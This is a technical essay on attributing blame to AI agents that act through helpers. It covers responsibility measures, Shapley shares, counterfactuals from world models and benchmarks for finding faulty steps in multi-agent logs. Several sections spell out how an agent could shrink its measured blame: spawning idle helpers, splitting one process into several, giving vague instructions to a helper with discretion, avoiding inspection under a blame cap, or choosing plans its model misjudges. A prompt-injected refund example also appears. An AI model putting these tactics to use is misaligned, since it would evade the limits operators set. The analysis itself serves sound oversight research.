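Using the highest score instead of the average raises both of the middle rows to 1, because each includes a combination of only the agent's own actions. It doesn't help in the top row, where the model contains no such combination. To use these scores, an operator therefore needs records going back to the hiring, even if the helpers have done nothing since.

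The rule from Alechina and colleagues also gives 1/(n + 1) if each helper has its own variable. If a single variable records whether any of the helpers deleted the files, we need to hold only that variable fixed, so the degree of responsibility is 1/2 however many helpers there are. A designer could use a shared variable to stop the degree from shrinking as helpers are added, but would first need to know which processes belong together.

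The older count in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* keeps the agent's degree of responsibility at 1 however many helpers stand idle. But the agent can lower its degree by telling its helpers not to wait. If the agent and nine helpers all delete the same files at once, the agent's action makes a difference only if all nine helpers act differently, so its degree is 1/10. The ten degrees add up to 1, so the charges to the agent and its helpers still total 1,000. With idle helpers, the formula from Triantafyllou and colleagues gives a total of only 100.

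### Splitting one helper into two

The Shapley value sets each participant's share of the outcome by averaging what that participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. The shares always add up to the whole outcome, but an agent can change its share by splitting one helper into several.

Suppose our agent's script and another company's process P delete the same 1,000 files at the same moment, and either alone would have deleted them all. Whichever joins first is credited with the whole deletion, and each joins first in half of the possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/2, or 500 files.

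The agent then replaces its script with two helpers. F finds the files and E erases them, and neither can do anything without the other. Three contributors can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Contributor that makes the difference |
|---|---|
| P, F, E | P |
| P, E, F | P |
| F, P, E | P |
| E, P, F | P |
| F, E, P | E |
| E, F, P | F |

P's share is 4/6, and F and E get 1/6 each. The agent's helpers together now have 1/3 of the blame, down from 1/2. The number of files attributed to them falls from 500 to about 333, and the other company's number rises from 500 to about 667, although the other company did nothing different.

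In general, if the agent uses r helpers that all have to take part, P makes the difference in every order except those in which it comes last. The helpers' combined share is therefore

1 / (r + 1).

With 99 helpers, it is 1/100, which again reduces the charge to 10 files. These figures follow from the definition of the Shapley value, not from experiments on AI agents.

Yoram Bachrach and Edith Elkind studied this kind of splitting, called false-name manipulation, in weighted voting games. In these games, each player has some votes, and a group wins if its votes reach a quota. A player can pretend to be several people and divide its votes among them. The file example is a game with a quota of 2. At first our agent and P have 2 votes each, so either can win alone. After the split, F and E have 1 vote each, and P still has 2.

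Splitting can also raise a player's share. If the quota is 4, two players with 2 votes each get 1/2 each, because every vote is needed. If one of them splits into E and F, each of the three players gets 1/3, so E and F together get 2/3. A player seeking influence would therefore split in this game, whereas an agent trying to avoid blame would split when the quota is 2. A designer can't correct for splitting by adding extra blame for every additional helper, since the right correction depends on how the helpers' work combines.

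Shapley shares describe what players could contribute in all possible orders, but an operator wants to know about one event. *A note on measuring voters' responsibility* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2009) proposes a measure of how much a voter contributed to a positive result, given how everyone actually voted. Using this measure still requires knowing who the voters are, which false names make harder.

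If no outside party is involved, the helpers' shares of the blame always add up to 1, so the agent gains nothing by dividing the work more finely unless each helper has its own allowance.

### Treating the agent and its helpers as one party

An operator can avoid these problems by counting an agent and all its helpers as a single party. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a related argument about people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither person makes him worse off than he would have been anyway. Parfit argued that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

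Applied to helpers, this means comparing the actual world with one in which the agent and all its helpers do nothing. In the two-round example, neither the agent nor its backup would then delete the files, so the charge is 1,000, whenever the accounting started. The nine spare helpers no longer dilute the score either. Their inaction now counts as the agent's own, so w = 9 and the degree is

1 / (10 − 9) = 1.

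F and E become one contributor again, with a share of 1/2, so splitting the script gains nothing. A standby process that belongs to somebody else can still reduce the agent's blame, because combining the agent with its own helpers doesn't remove that process from the comparison.

The remedy needs a rule for deciding who belongs to the group. Parfit defined the group that does the harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. If the group didn't have to be the smallest, we could add any bystander to it. Halpern's definition of cause has a similar requirement for the same reason.

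For Armstrong's two AIs, Parfit's rule gives the right group, because the files survive only if both AIs do nothing. It works less well for a standby that belongs to another company. The smallest group is then our agent and the standby's owner, so the owner would answer for 1,000 files its process never touched. The rule can also give several groups for one outcome. If it takes two of three helpers to delete the files and all three act, any two could have saved the files by doing nothing, so there are three smallest groups. The operator also can't set an allowance for a group in advance if its members depend on what goes wrong.

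Membership could also be based on a shared plan. In the model used by Alechina and colleagues, a plan assigns each task to an agent, and all the agents have agreed to it. A standby would then be a member if the plan assigns it to take over when the first agent fails. Two agents with different owners would also be members if they agreed to work together. But Alechina and colleagues wanted to explain why a team failed at something it openly set out to do. Agents trying to evade a limit have no reason to write their plan down, and two AIs that happen to have the same task may never have agreed to anything.

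Membership based on who started or instructed a helper is easier to check, though defining a helper is still difficult. The list has to include helpers that never did anything, because idle helpers are the ones that dilute the score, and it has to keep helpers that the agent no longer controls. This rule covers every example in which our agent arranged its own backup. It doesn't cover Armstrong's original pair, since neither AI started or instructed the other, unless the rule also counts whoever gave both of them the task.

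A wider rule puts more agents under one limit, but it also makes each agent accountable for what the others do. If all the agents in a company share an allowance of 10 deletions, one careless agent can use it up before the others start work. The operator may then raise the allowance until every agent can work, which would let a single agent use all of it for something harmful.

For some resources, the operator can put the limit on the resource itself. A file server could refuse to delete more than 10 files a day, whoever asks. This would stop the agent, its script, F and E, and both of Armstrong's AIs without identifying any of them as a group. But one agent's deletions could block another's legitimate request, and the limit protects only what the operator controls. The operator can't put such a limit on a stranger's server, a stock market or an employee's opinions, so in those cases the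 operator still has to decide whose actions belong together.

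## Whether a world model can supply the counterfactuals

Almost every way of deciding what an agent is responsible for compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. An agent that plans ahead already has a world model, which predicts what will follow from each action it might take. Even if those predictions are perfect, the model may not determine what would have happened in a particular case, so it can't always supply the comparison.

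### Floods and failing disks

Suppose our agent can start a helper that moves 1,000 files from an old disk to a new one. Let A be 1 if the helper moves the files, and let D be 1 if the files disappear that night. Each is 0 otherwise. Let U be the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1.

In the flood model, both disks stand in a basement that floods on half of all nights, and a flood destroys both:

D := U

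In the disk model there are no floods, but exactly one disk fails each night. The new disk fails if U = 1, and the old one fails if U = 0:

D := U if A = 1
D := 1 − U if A = 0

An experimenter could move the files on randomly chosen nights and leave them alone on the others. Under both models, the files would disappear on half the nights whether or not the helper moved them, so this experiment can't distinguish the models however long it runs.

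Suppose the helper moved the files and they disappeared. In both models, U must have been 1. If we keep U at 1 and set A to 0, the flood still destroys the files in the flood model, but they survive on the old disk in the disk model. Moving the files is therefore a but-for cause of their loss only in the disk model. The agent's charge is 0 in the flood model and 1,000 in the disk model, and we can't determine which is correct from predictions, even perfect ones.

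*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses the same pair of equations for a patient who received a treatment and died. Without the treatment, the patient would still have died in one model but would have survived in the other. A randomized trial would find no effect in either model.

Anyone who inspected the disks the next morning could tell a flood from a failed disk, but the experiment can't because it records only A and D. Software can sometimes record chance itself. If all the randomness in a system comes from a stored seed (the number that starts a random-number generator), an operator can rerun the same night with the same seed and a different action. But a seed doesn't reproduce what employees or other companies' servers would have done.

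Knowing the causal graph, which shows which variables directly affect which others, may also help. Triantafyllou and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if all models with the same graph and the same distribution of observed data give it the same value. The graph distinguishes our two models, because only the disk model has an arrow from A to D. But the graph doesn't help if both dangers exist. Suppose the disk model applies on a randomly chosen fraction r of nights, and the flood model applies on the rest. All these mixtures have the arrow, and in all of them the files are lost half the time. But the probability that moving the files was a but-for cause of their loss is r, which could be any value above 0, up to and including 1.

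### What experiments leave open

Bareinboim and colleagues describe three layers of causal questions, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. Their invented example of a drug shows how much the answers can differ. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But doctors mostly give the drug to patients with a natural resistance to the disease. If everyone had to take it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. A third question is whether the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, and about 98% of them would not have.

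The causal hierarchy theorem shows, roughly, that for almost every structural causal model, data from one layer cannot answer every question at higher layers. If we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that experiments could settle every counterfactual in it would be zero.

The theorem has exceptions, and some matter for helpers. If a script always runs when the agent starts it and always deletes the files, experiments settle all the counterfactuals about the agent, the script and the files. Even where the theorem applies, some counterfactuals can still be answered. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much research on causal inference studies which extra assumptions make particular questions answerable.

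Experiments can also narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose the files disappear on 60 nights in 100 if the agent acts, and on 50 if it does nothing. The agent's action was necessary for at least 10 of the 60 losses, because at most 50 would have occurred anyway. It was necessary for at most 50, because the files survive on only 50 nights in 100 when the agent does nothing. After a loss, the probability that the agent was a but-for cause is therefore between 1/6 and 5/6.

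If the action raises the frequency of losses from 1 night in 100 to 90 in 100, the same reasoning gives a probability between 89/90 and 1, which is a narrow enough range for any practical limit. If a disaster happens on 1 night in 100 whatever the agent does, the range is from 0 to 1. We therefore learn most from experiments about actions with large effects, and least about routine actions that precede a rare disaster.

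### Assumptions that choose an answer

To get a single number, a designer has to assume something about how chance works. For outcomes that either happen or don't, designers usually assume *monotonicity*, meaning that an action that makes an outcome more likely on average never prevents it in any individual case. With 60 losses instead of 50, the probability that the agent was a but-for cause is then exactly 1/6.

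In general, assuming monotonicity gives the lowest probability that the experiments allow, so a limit that relies on it favors the agent wherever the experiments leave the probability uncertain. The assumption is false whenever a helper replaces one risk with another. In the disk model, moving the files destroys them on some nights and saves them on others, but monotonicity excludes that model and leaves the flood model. Using the highest allowed probability instead would hold the agent responsible for almost any rare disaster that followed its actions.

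*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) extends the idea to outcomes with more than two possible values. The table uses the probabilities from one of the paper's examples.

| Outcome | Probability if the agent acts | Probability if it does nothing | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
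| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

One way to model chance is to lay the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and let a random point U on the line determine the outcome. Suppose the agent acts and outcome 2 follows. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 covers the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5. If the agent does nothing, outcome 3 covers that stretch, so the model implies that outcome 3 would have happened instead. This is odd, because doing nothing makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. If we use the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the model gives the same probabilities in every experiment but implies that outcome 4 would have happened.

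Oberst and Sontag exclude the odd answer with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. It allows the outcome to change from i to j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i. This excludes outcome 3 in our example but allows outcome 4.

They also provide a model that satisfies the condition. A Gumbel-max model draws a random number gⱼ for each possible outcome j from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and then selects

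the outcome j with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability of outcome j. To answer a counterfactual question, we sample random numbers that are consistent with what happened, substitute the probabilities for the alternative action and find the largest value again.

This method works with any model that gives probabilities for a finite set of outcomes, including one learned from data. Triantafyllou and colleagues used it in their card-game experiment on responsibility. But Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't distinguish a Gumbel-max model from any other mechanism with the same probabilities. They don't know whether other models could also satisfy the same condition and fit any set of probabilities.

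In the hurricane example, if making breakfast leaves each of the ten coasts with a 0.1 probability of being hit, a Gumbel-max model implies that the storm would have struck the same coast anyway. The agent that makes breakfast then has a charge of zero, while the agent that deliberately steers the storm to the third coast has a charge of 0.9. These charges are sensible, but the assumption behind them is false in this example, because making breakfast did change the storm's path nine times out of ten.

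Triantafyllou and colleagues use a different assumption, *noise monotonicity*, to calculate agent-specific effects. It requires ranking each variable's possible values so that, with the variable's causes held fixed, a larger noise value never produces a lower-ranked result. Laying the outcomes along a line in a fixed order satisfies this requirement.

Noise monotonicity gives each counterfactual a single answer that can be calculated from ordinary data, which counterfactual stability alone does not. But Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that for any ranking of the outcomes, some model fits the data, so no one can tell from the data which ranking is right. In the example with four outcomes, changing the ranking changes the answer from outcome 3 to outcome 4. It's easy to justify ranking outcomes by the number of files lost, but hard to see how anyone could justify a ranking of the coasts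 a storm might hit.

### What might have happened

Another approach is to leave the result of chance open. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, allows an equation to give a set of possible values instead of one. If the helper may affect whether the files survive, we can write

D ∈ {0, 1} if A = 1
D ∈ {0, 1} if A = 0

After the helper moves the files and they disappear, we change the first line to D = 1, because that is what happened, and leave the second line open. In Beckers's sense, an outcome counterfactually depends on an action if it *might* have been different without that action. The files might have survived if the helper had left them alone, so their loss depends on the move.

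Nobody has to specify how chance in the actual world is related to chance in the imagined one, but the answer now depends on whether the graph has an arrow from A to D. The flood model has no such arrow, so changing A doesn't change the loss. The mixed models have one, so the loss depends on the move even if the disk model applies on only one night in a thousand. The agent that makes breakfast would likewise be responsible for the hurricane. Beckers also considers a stricter condition, that the outcome would certainly have been different, but no action can meet it if either outcome could happen by chance when the agent does nothing.

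For actual causation, Beckers looks for this kind of dependence in simplified versions of the model. In the case of the script with a standby, we remove the arrow from the standby to the files:

D = 1 if H = 1
D ∈ {0, 1} if H = 0

Without the agent's command, the files might then have survived, so the command was an actual cause of their loss. Beckers justifies the simplification by arguing that our model may be only the simplest one that fits the data, so we should take seriously that the real system may allow more than the model does. This is reasonable when nobody has seen the standby run. However, the simplified models become less plausible as we remove more arrows, and a rule for holding agents responsible would have to specify how much that matters.

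*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) lets the modeler choose how the actual and imagined worlds are related. Structural causal models require the two worlds to share all their noise. Park and colleagues also allow them to be independent, or to share only some information. Suppose the files were lost in the actual world. If they would face a separate coin toss in the imagined world, they would have survived there with probability 1/2, and the charge would be 500. The framework makes the choice explicit, but an operator still has to decide which choice is correct.

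Halpern and Pass define a cause as a but-for cause given some true statement C, and show that this definition doesn't need structural causal models. This lets them discuss causes that structural equations handle badly, such as someone's beliefs. But they take the counterfactuals as given, so someone still has to say whether the files would have survived on the old disk.

Their definition also depends on which statements C may be. Suppose C can be "the agent acted or the files survived", which is true whenever the agent acted. If we hold C fixed and suppose the agent did not act, it follows that the files survived. The same construction would make any action a cause of any loss. Halpern and Pass make their definition relative to a chosen language. If that language contains only statements about the values of variables, joined by "and", the definition agrees with Halpern's. Choosing the language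 therefore matters as much as choosing the variables in a structural model.

### Blame under an uncertain model

If nobody knows which model is right, an operator can average over the possibilities. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame does this, using the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the agent gives the disk model a probability q and the flood model a probability 1 − q. Before it moves the files, its degree of blame for a loss is

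q × 1/2 × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q/2,

because in the disk model it causes a loss half the time. With q = 0.2, the charge is 100 files. After a loss, its average degree of responsibility is q, which gives a charge of 200.

Both models predict losses equally well, so if the agent sees only A and D, it never gets a reason to change q. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* notes that these probabilities represent what an agent believes, not how often things happen. An agent that starts with q = 0.01 can therefore keep its charge low forever without ignoring any evidence. To prevent this, the operator rather than the agent would have to choose q.

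Blaming an agent based on its beliefs may also encourage it to stay ignorant, depending on how the operator uses the charge. Suppose a helper is harmless with probability 0.99 and will delete 1,000 files with probability 0.01. If the agent starts the helper without reading its program, the expected charge is 10 files.

If the agent's penalty is proportional to its expected charge, the agent has no reason to avoid reading the program. It can read the program, then start the helper if the helper is harmless or look for another if it isn't. At worst, the information doesn't change what the agent does.

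A cap of 10 files gives the opposite incentive. If the agent doesn't read the program, its expected charge is exactly 10 and it may start the helper every time, whereas reading the program would make it give up the helper in one case out of 100. With a 2% chance of harm, the expected charge would be 20, so the agent could start the helper only after reading the program and finding it harmless. A cap on blame therefore encourages the agent to inspect helpers it suspects and to avoid inspecting those it thinks are probably safe. This follows from the formula, but no one appears to have tested whether AI agents avoid information for this reason. An operator could remove the incentive by basing the charge on what a reasonable inspection would have found.

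### What the agent's absence would mean

A model also needs to know what "the agent does nothing" means. Suppose an operator would replace an idle agent with probability s, and the replacement would delete the same 1,000 files. If we let people respond as they normally would, the agent's charge is

1,000 × (1 − s).

With s = 0.95, it is 50 files. This mostly measures how easy the agent is to replace, so an agent that thousands of companies use and could restart within a minute would be responsible for almost nothing.

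If we suppose instead that the agent does nothing and nobody replaces it, the charge is 1,000. Halpern's definition allows this comparison because nobody actually started a replacement, and we can hold that fact fixed. But the comparison makes less sense for work that somebody has to do. If an agent manages a hospital's medicine orders badly, comparing the outcome with ordering no medicine at all makes it look as if the agent saved lives.

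Medical malpractice law offers a third comparison. As Oberst and Sontag mention, a patient has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury, so the comparison is with adequate treatment rather than no treatment. If a competent agent would have deleted 200 temporary files to free disk space and ours deleted 1,000, ours would be responsible for the extra 800. An operator who uses this comparison needs a standard for competent work, and writing one takes human judgment.

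The counterfactual also depends on whether we suppose that someone forced the agent to do nothing or that we observed it doing nothing. Park and colleagues illustrate the difference with a student who missed a revision class and failed an exam. Whether the student would have passed if *forced* to attend is a different question from whether the student would have passed if *observed* attending, since students who choose to attend may differ in other ways. Similarly, an agent may be idle because its operator canceled the task or because the files were already gone. Most idle agents in ordinary logs are idle for reasons like these, so a world model trained on those logs may poorly estimate what would happen if someone stopped an agent in the middle of its work.

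The model's variables limit which cases we can compare. If it has a single variable for "a clean-up job ran", we can't hold another company's job idle while changing the agent's. A model may also leave out a helper altogether. Suppose another company's standby is ready on half of all nights, but the model has no variable for it. The model learns that the files always disappear if the agent starts its script, and disappear half the time if it doesn't. The probability that the script was a but-for cause of any given loss is then 1/2, which gives a charge of 500.

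If the agent can see the standby, it can start its script only on nights when the standby isn't ready. Every loss it causes then depends entirely on its command, so its but-for charge should be 1,000, but the model still gives 500.

### Which views need only predictions

Some rules avoid counterfactuals about particular cases. The table shows the charge for an agent whose helper moves the files, averaged over the possible results of the coin toss.

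| Rule | Flood model | Disk model | Are predictions enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the expected losses with and without the move | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Expected difference between the actual night and the same night without the move | 0 | 1,000 | No |
| But-for responsibility for a loss | 0 | 500 | No |
| Delegation log | 0 | 0 | Yes, if the log is complete |

The top row is the version of the total-difference penalty that counts only foreseeable effects, as Armstrong and Levinstein's does. It needs one forecast for each action. The second row is Arbital's original formula, which compares outcomes before averaging, so computing it requires knowing how the outcomes in the two worlds would have paired up on each night. Attainable utility preservation, like the first, needs only predictions, because it compares what the agent could expect to achieve after different actions.

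Subtracting the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents requires more from a world model. The measure that Triantafyllou and colleagues use in their experiments is defined for a particular run, so it is a counterfactual. They also define a version that averages over all runs, but prove that when the outcome comes more than one step after the action, this version isn't identifiable either. This is because it combines the actions some agents would take in one world with the actions others would take in another.

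Actual causation and degrees of responsibility also need counterfactuals unless the system is deterministic or the operator can rerun it with the same noise. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that several models can represent the same group of agents correctly and still imply different counterfactuals, so the choice of model can greatly affect which agents count as causes.

A delegation log shows who started the helper, without the use of a world model. The charge based on the log is zero here because the helper deleted nothing. Deciding whether the move led to the loss would again require a counterfactual.

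For an operator who only wants to keep the total number of lost files low, the zero in the top row is arguably correct, because moving the files saves them as often as it destroys them. But the operator can't hold the agent accountable by comparing forecasts when another company's standby would have carried out the deletion anyway. That still requires holding the standby idle or using a log.

### Plans that look safe because the model is wrong

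A planner that minimizes its modeled responsibility favors plans whose responsibility the model underestimates over those whose responsibility it overestimates, so the plans it chooses are not a random sample. *Embedded Agency* describes the same selection effect in agents that search hard for the highest estimate.

Suppose every available plan would make the agent responsible for 100 files. The world model predicts this correctly for 90% of plans, but for the other 10% it omits a helper and gives the plan a charge of zero. If the errors are independent, an agent that compares 10 plans has a 65% chance of finding at least one with a charge of zero, and an agent that compares 50 has a 99.5% chance. An agent that picks the lowest charge among 50 plans will therefore almost always pick one that the model got wrong. The agent doesn't have to intend any deception, because the plan with the missing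 helper looks like the safest one.

Errors in a world model's predictions eventually show up in the results, but errors in its counterfactuals may never do so. If the model predicts that a plan will lose no files and 1,000 disappear, the operator knows that something is wrong and can correct the model. If the model wrongly indicates that the files would have disappeared anyway, later events may never contradict it. A planner that selects for such errors can therefore keep using the same one.

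No one appears to have tested this argument on an agent that minimizes its own modeled responsibility. In the nearest demonstration, Oberst and Sontag studied a treatment policy chosen to maximize reward. They simulated sepsis patients with four vital signs, and a fifth of the patients also had diabetes. A near-optimal policy with access to all this information treated 1,000 patients. They then hid the glucose readings and the diabetes, learned a model from the remaining data and computed the best policy under that model.

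Two standard evaluation methods and a counterfactual evaluation using the same learned model and the Gumbel-max assumption all rated the new policy above the original. When Oberst and Sontag ran the new policy in the simulator, it did worse than the original. The simulator discharged patients only when all four vital signs were normal and treatment had stopped. Glucose problems were fairly rare, so the model had learned that stopping treatment usually led to discharge if the three visible signs were normal. The new policy would therefore stop treating some patients whose glucose was dangerously low.

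Oberst and Sontag's example shows that a counterfactual check can repeat the mistake of the model it relies on. They built the example so that the new policy would do badly, so it can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur. In about 10% of the 1,000 cases, the patient died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag suggest that doctors review such cases individually. In the case they examine in detail, the hidden glucose readings reveal the error immediately. An operator checking why an agent's charge is so low would likewise need evidence from outside the agent's model, such as a list of the processes that were actually running.

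## What attribution has achieved on running AI agent systems

A log of what actually ran is one source of outside evidence. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well people and language models can read the log of a failed run and identify which agent caused the failure and at which step, a task they call failure attribution.

### The Who&When benchmark

Most of this work uses the Who&When benchmark, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 184 logs in which a team of language-model agents failed to answer a real-world question. An algorithm designed the teams in 126 of the logs, which have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs, which have up to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with agents that browse the web and read files.

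Each log has a label naming one agent and one step. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An error at step t is decisive if

Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0,

and the label is meant to be the earliest decisive error. The correction leaves earlier steps alone and makes the later ones correct as well. This is a but-for test with a generous comparison world. If an agent's script deletes our 1,000 files and a teammate's standby would have deleted them otherwise, correcting the agent's step also corrects the standby, so the files survive and the agent is to blame. If the standby belongs to someone outside the team, nothing corrects it and the test misses the agent's part in the loss.

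Three experts assigned the labels by reading the logs, without running these corrections. Each spent 23 to 31 hours and marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. Their guideline also differs from the formula. If several agents made mistakes, the expert has to pick the one whose mistake was most serious, even if another agent's mistake came earlier. The expert has to pick an agent even if none made an obvious mistake.

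Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to reproduce the labels. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. When it read step by step until something looked wrong, it found the right step 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. These figures are averages over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the question. The step-by-step method found the right step 25.5% of the time on short logs with the answer supplied, but only 7.0% on long ones. On logs of more than about 90 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the right step was close to zero.

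A model can name the right agent without identifying what went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o picked the right agent in 59.8% of the long logs but the right step in only 6.9%.

An operator who counts an agent and all its helpers as one party only has to distinguish that party's effects from everyone else's, and doesn't need to know which member of the party made the mistake. Who&When can't measure how well a method distinguishes between parties, because all the agents in a log belong to the same team.

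### Better scores in 2026

The best methods of 2026 first work out how the steps in a log depend on each other. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which divides a log into subtasks and draws a graph of which steps used which results. A language model writes acceptance criteria for each subtask, and CHIEF works backward from the failure to find steps that didn't meet them. It then tries to separate the original error from later steps that only passed it on. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar graph and uses a model to simulate how the run would have ended if particular steps had been corrected.

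The table shows the percentage of logs in which each method found the labeled step when it had the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| FAMAS (2025), which reruns the task many times | 23.8 | 41.4 |
| CHIEF (2026) | 52.0 | 29.3 |
| DCFA (2026), best of six models | 53.2 | 24.1 |

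When CHIEF isn't given the correct answer, its score falls to 45.6% on short logs and stays the same on long ones. With the answer, it names the right agent about 77% of the time on both kinds of log. DCFA's two figures come from different models, and its averages over all six models are 44.8% on short logs and 20.7% on long ones. There are only 58 long logs, and CHIEF gets 17 of them right while DCFA gets 14. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has since reported a method with higher step accuracy than the others it compares, including CHIEF, on both kinds of log.

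Attribution is still difficult on longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) collects 1,140 failed runs, and in half of them the original error comes at least 48 steps before the end. The best of five existing methods found the step with the original error in 13.2% of the runs. A new method that compares each instruction with how the recipient carried it out found it in 24.1%.

Other results are more encouraging. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, has 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted an error, and kept only those that then failed, so the labels rest on an experiment instead of an expert's opinion. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution is nearly saturated on the single-agent runs. This suggests that handovers between agents cause much of the difficulty, though an inserted error may also be easier to spot than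 one that arises naturally.

### When the experts disagree

Low scores may partly reflect how the logs were labelled. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts marked every faulty step in 289 logs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. Several answers sampled from a model matched the range of expert opinion well.

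*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found more agreement among its three annotators. Before the annotators discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Several plausible attributions are useful to a developer looking for something to fix. They are less useful for enforcing a limit, because the operator has to decide how much to count against each agent. If one expert blames the agent and another blames its helper, the amount counted against each depends on whose view of competent work the operator adopts.

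### Whether an obedient helper is at fault

The labeling rules also decide, often in a single line, questions on which the four views differ. *CoLFA* (2026) reports that for handovers in LongRCA Bench, the experts blame the step that gave the instruction if the instruction already contained the decisive error, and the recipient if it departed from the instruction or added a new decisive error. The guideline for Who&When has no rule about obeying instructions.

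When a planner keeps sending work to another agent in a loop, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner if it repeats the same command despite error messages. If the planner tries sensible new approaches and the other agent keeps failing, CHIEF attributes the failure to the other agent. It assigns no responsibility for an error that a later step corrected.

These rules work well for our deletion script, which ran as instructed, so the fault lies with the agent that started it. They work less well when the request is vague. If the agent asks a language model to make room on the disk and the model deletes 1,000 files, the blame is likely to fall on the model because the instruction contains no obvious error. Training or testing on such labels will then favor methods that don't blame the agent. A high score on the benchmark shows that a method applies the benchmark's rule, which may not be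 the rule an operator needs.

### Running the task again from one step

CHIEF and DCFA rely on a language model to estimate what would have happened if a step had been different. A more direct approach is to change the step and run the system again. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, object that the results can be unstable, because changing one step often changes the later prompts, the tool outputs and how the agents coordinate.

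Shah (2026) addresses this instability in *Causal Agent Replay* by running many continuations and comparing how often they end badly. The software treats a recorded run as a structural causal model. At each step k, the agent's language model receives a state sₖ, which contains its instructions and the history so far, and randomly samples an action aₖ based on that state. A tool then returns a result. At the end, a user-supplied function scores the outcome.

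To test step k, the software keeps all earlier steps as they were, draws a new action from the same model in the same state, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times. If the original run ended badly,

effect of step k = 1 − P(bad outcome when step k is redrawn).

Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose the agent decides to refund half the time when it receives this message. Redrawing the decision gives an effect of 0.5. Redrawing the refund has no effect, because the agent has already decided. But redrawing the order lookup, which was harmless, also gives an effect of 0.5, because it means redrawing every later step, including the decision.

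Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is above zero after allowing for sampling error. This is the last point at which a new decision could still have saved the run. In the example, this rule correctly identifies the decision to refund.

### How a helper's discretion shifts the blame

Shah doesn't discuss delegation, but we can apply the rule to it if we treat the helper's decision as a later step in the same run. Suppose the agent might tell a helper to clear the disk, and the helper deletes 1,000 files only if it gets that instruction. The table shows how often the files are lost when we redraw each decision.

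| Agent and helper | Loss if we redraw the agent's instruction | Loss if we redraw the helper's decision | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives the instruction half the time; helper always obeys | 50% | 100% | Agent |
| Agent gives it half the time; helper then deletes the files 60% of the time | 30% | 60% | Helper |
| Agent always gives it; helper always obeys | 100% | 100% | Nobody |

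The agent keeps the blame for a loss unless its helper had discretion, in which case all the blame passes to the helper. This is sensible for deciding what to repair, because the helper's decision was the last chance to prevent the loss. As a limit on the agent's responsibility, it has the same weakness as the intervening-choice rule, since an agent can avoid blame by giving a vague instruction to a helper that decides for itself.

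Even a little discretion can be enough to shift the blame to the helper, depending on how many continuations the operator runs. Suppose the helper follows the instruction to delete the files 99% of the time. With 20 continuations, there is about an 82% chance that all 20 end in deletion, in which case the helper's decision will appear to have no effect and the agent will be blamed. With 1,000 continuations, the helper will spare the files in about ten, which is enough to show that its decision has an effect, so the helper will be blamed instead.

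The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Redrawing an action from the same model measures how much the agent's choices vary. If an agent would delete the files every time, its choices don't vary, so the rule assigns no effect to any step and would miss the most reliably harmful agents.

Shah's software can also force a chosen action instead of redrawing one. If we force the agent to give no instruction, the files survive in all three rows, and the agent is held responsible for the whole loss. The software can therefore run the ordinary but-for test too, and the agent escapes responsibility because of the rule for choosing a step.

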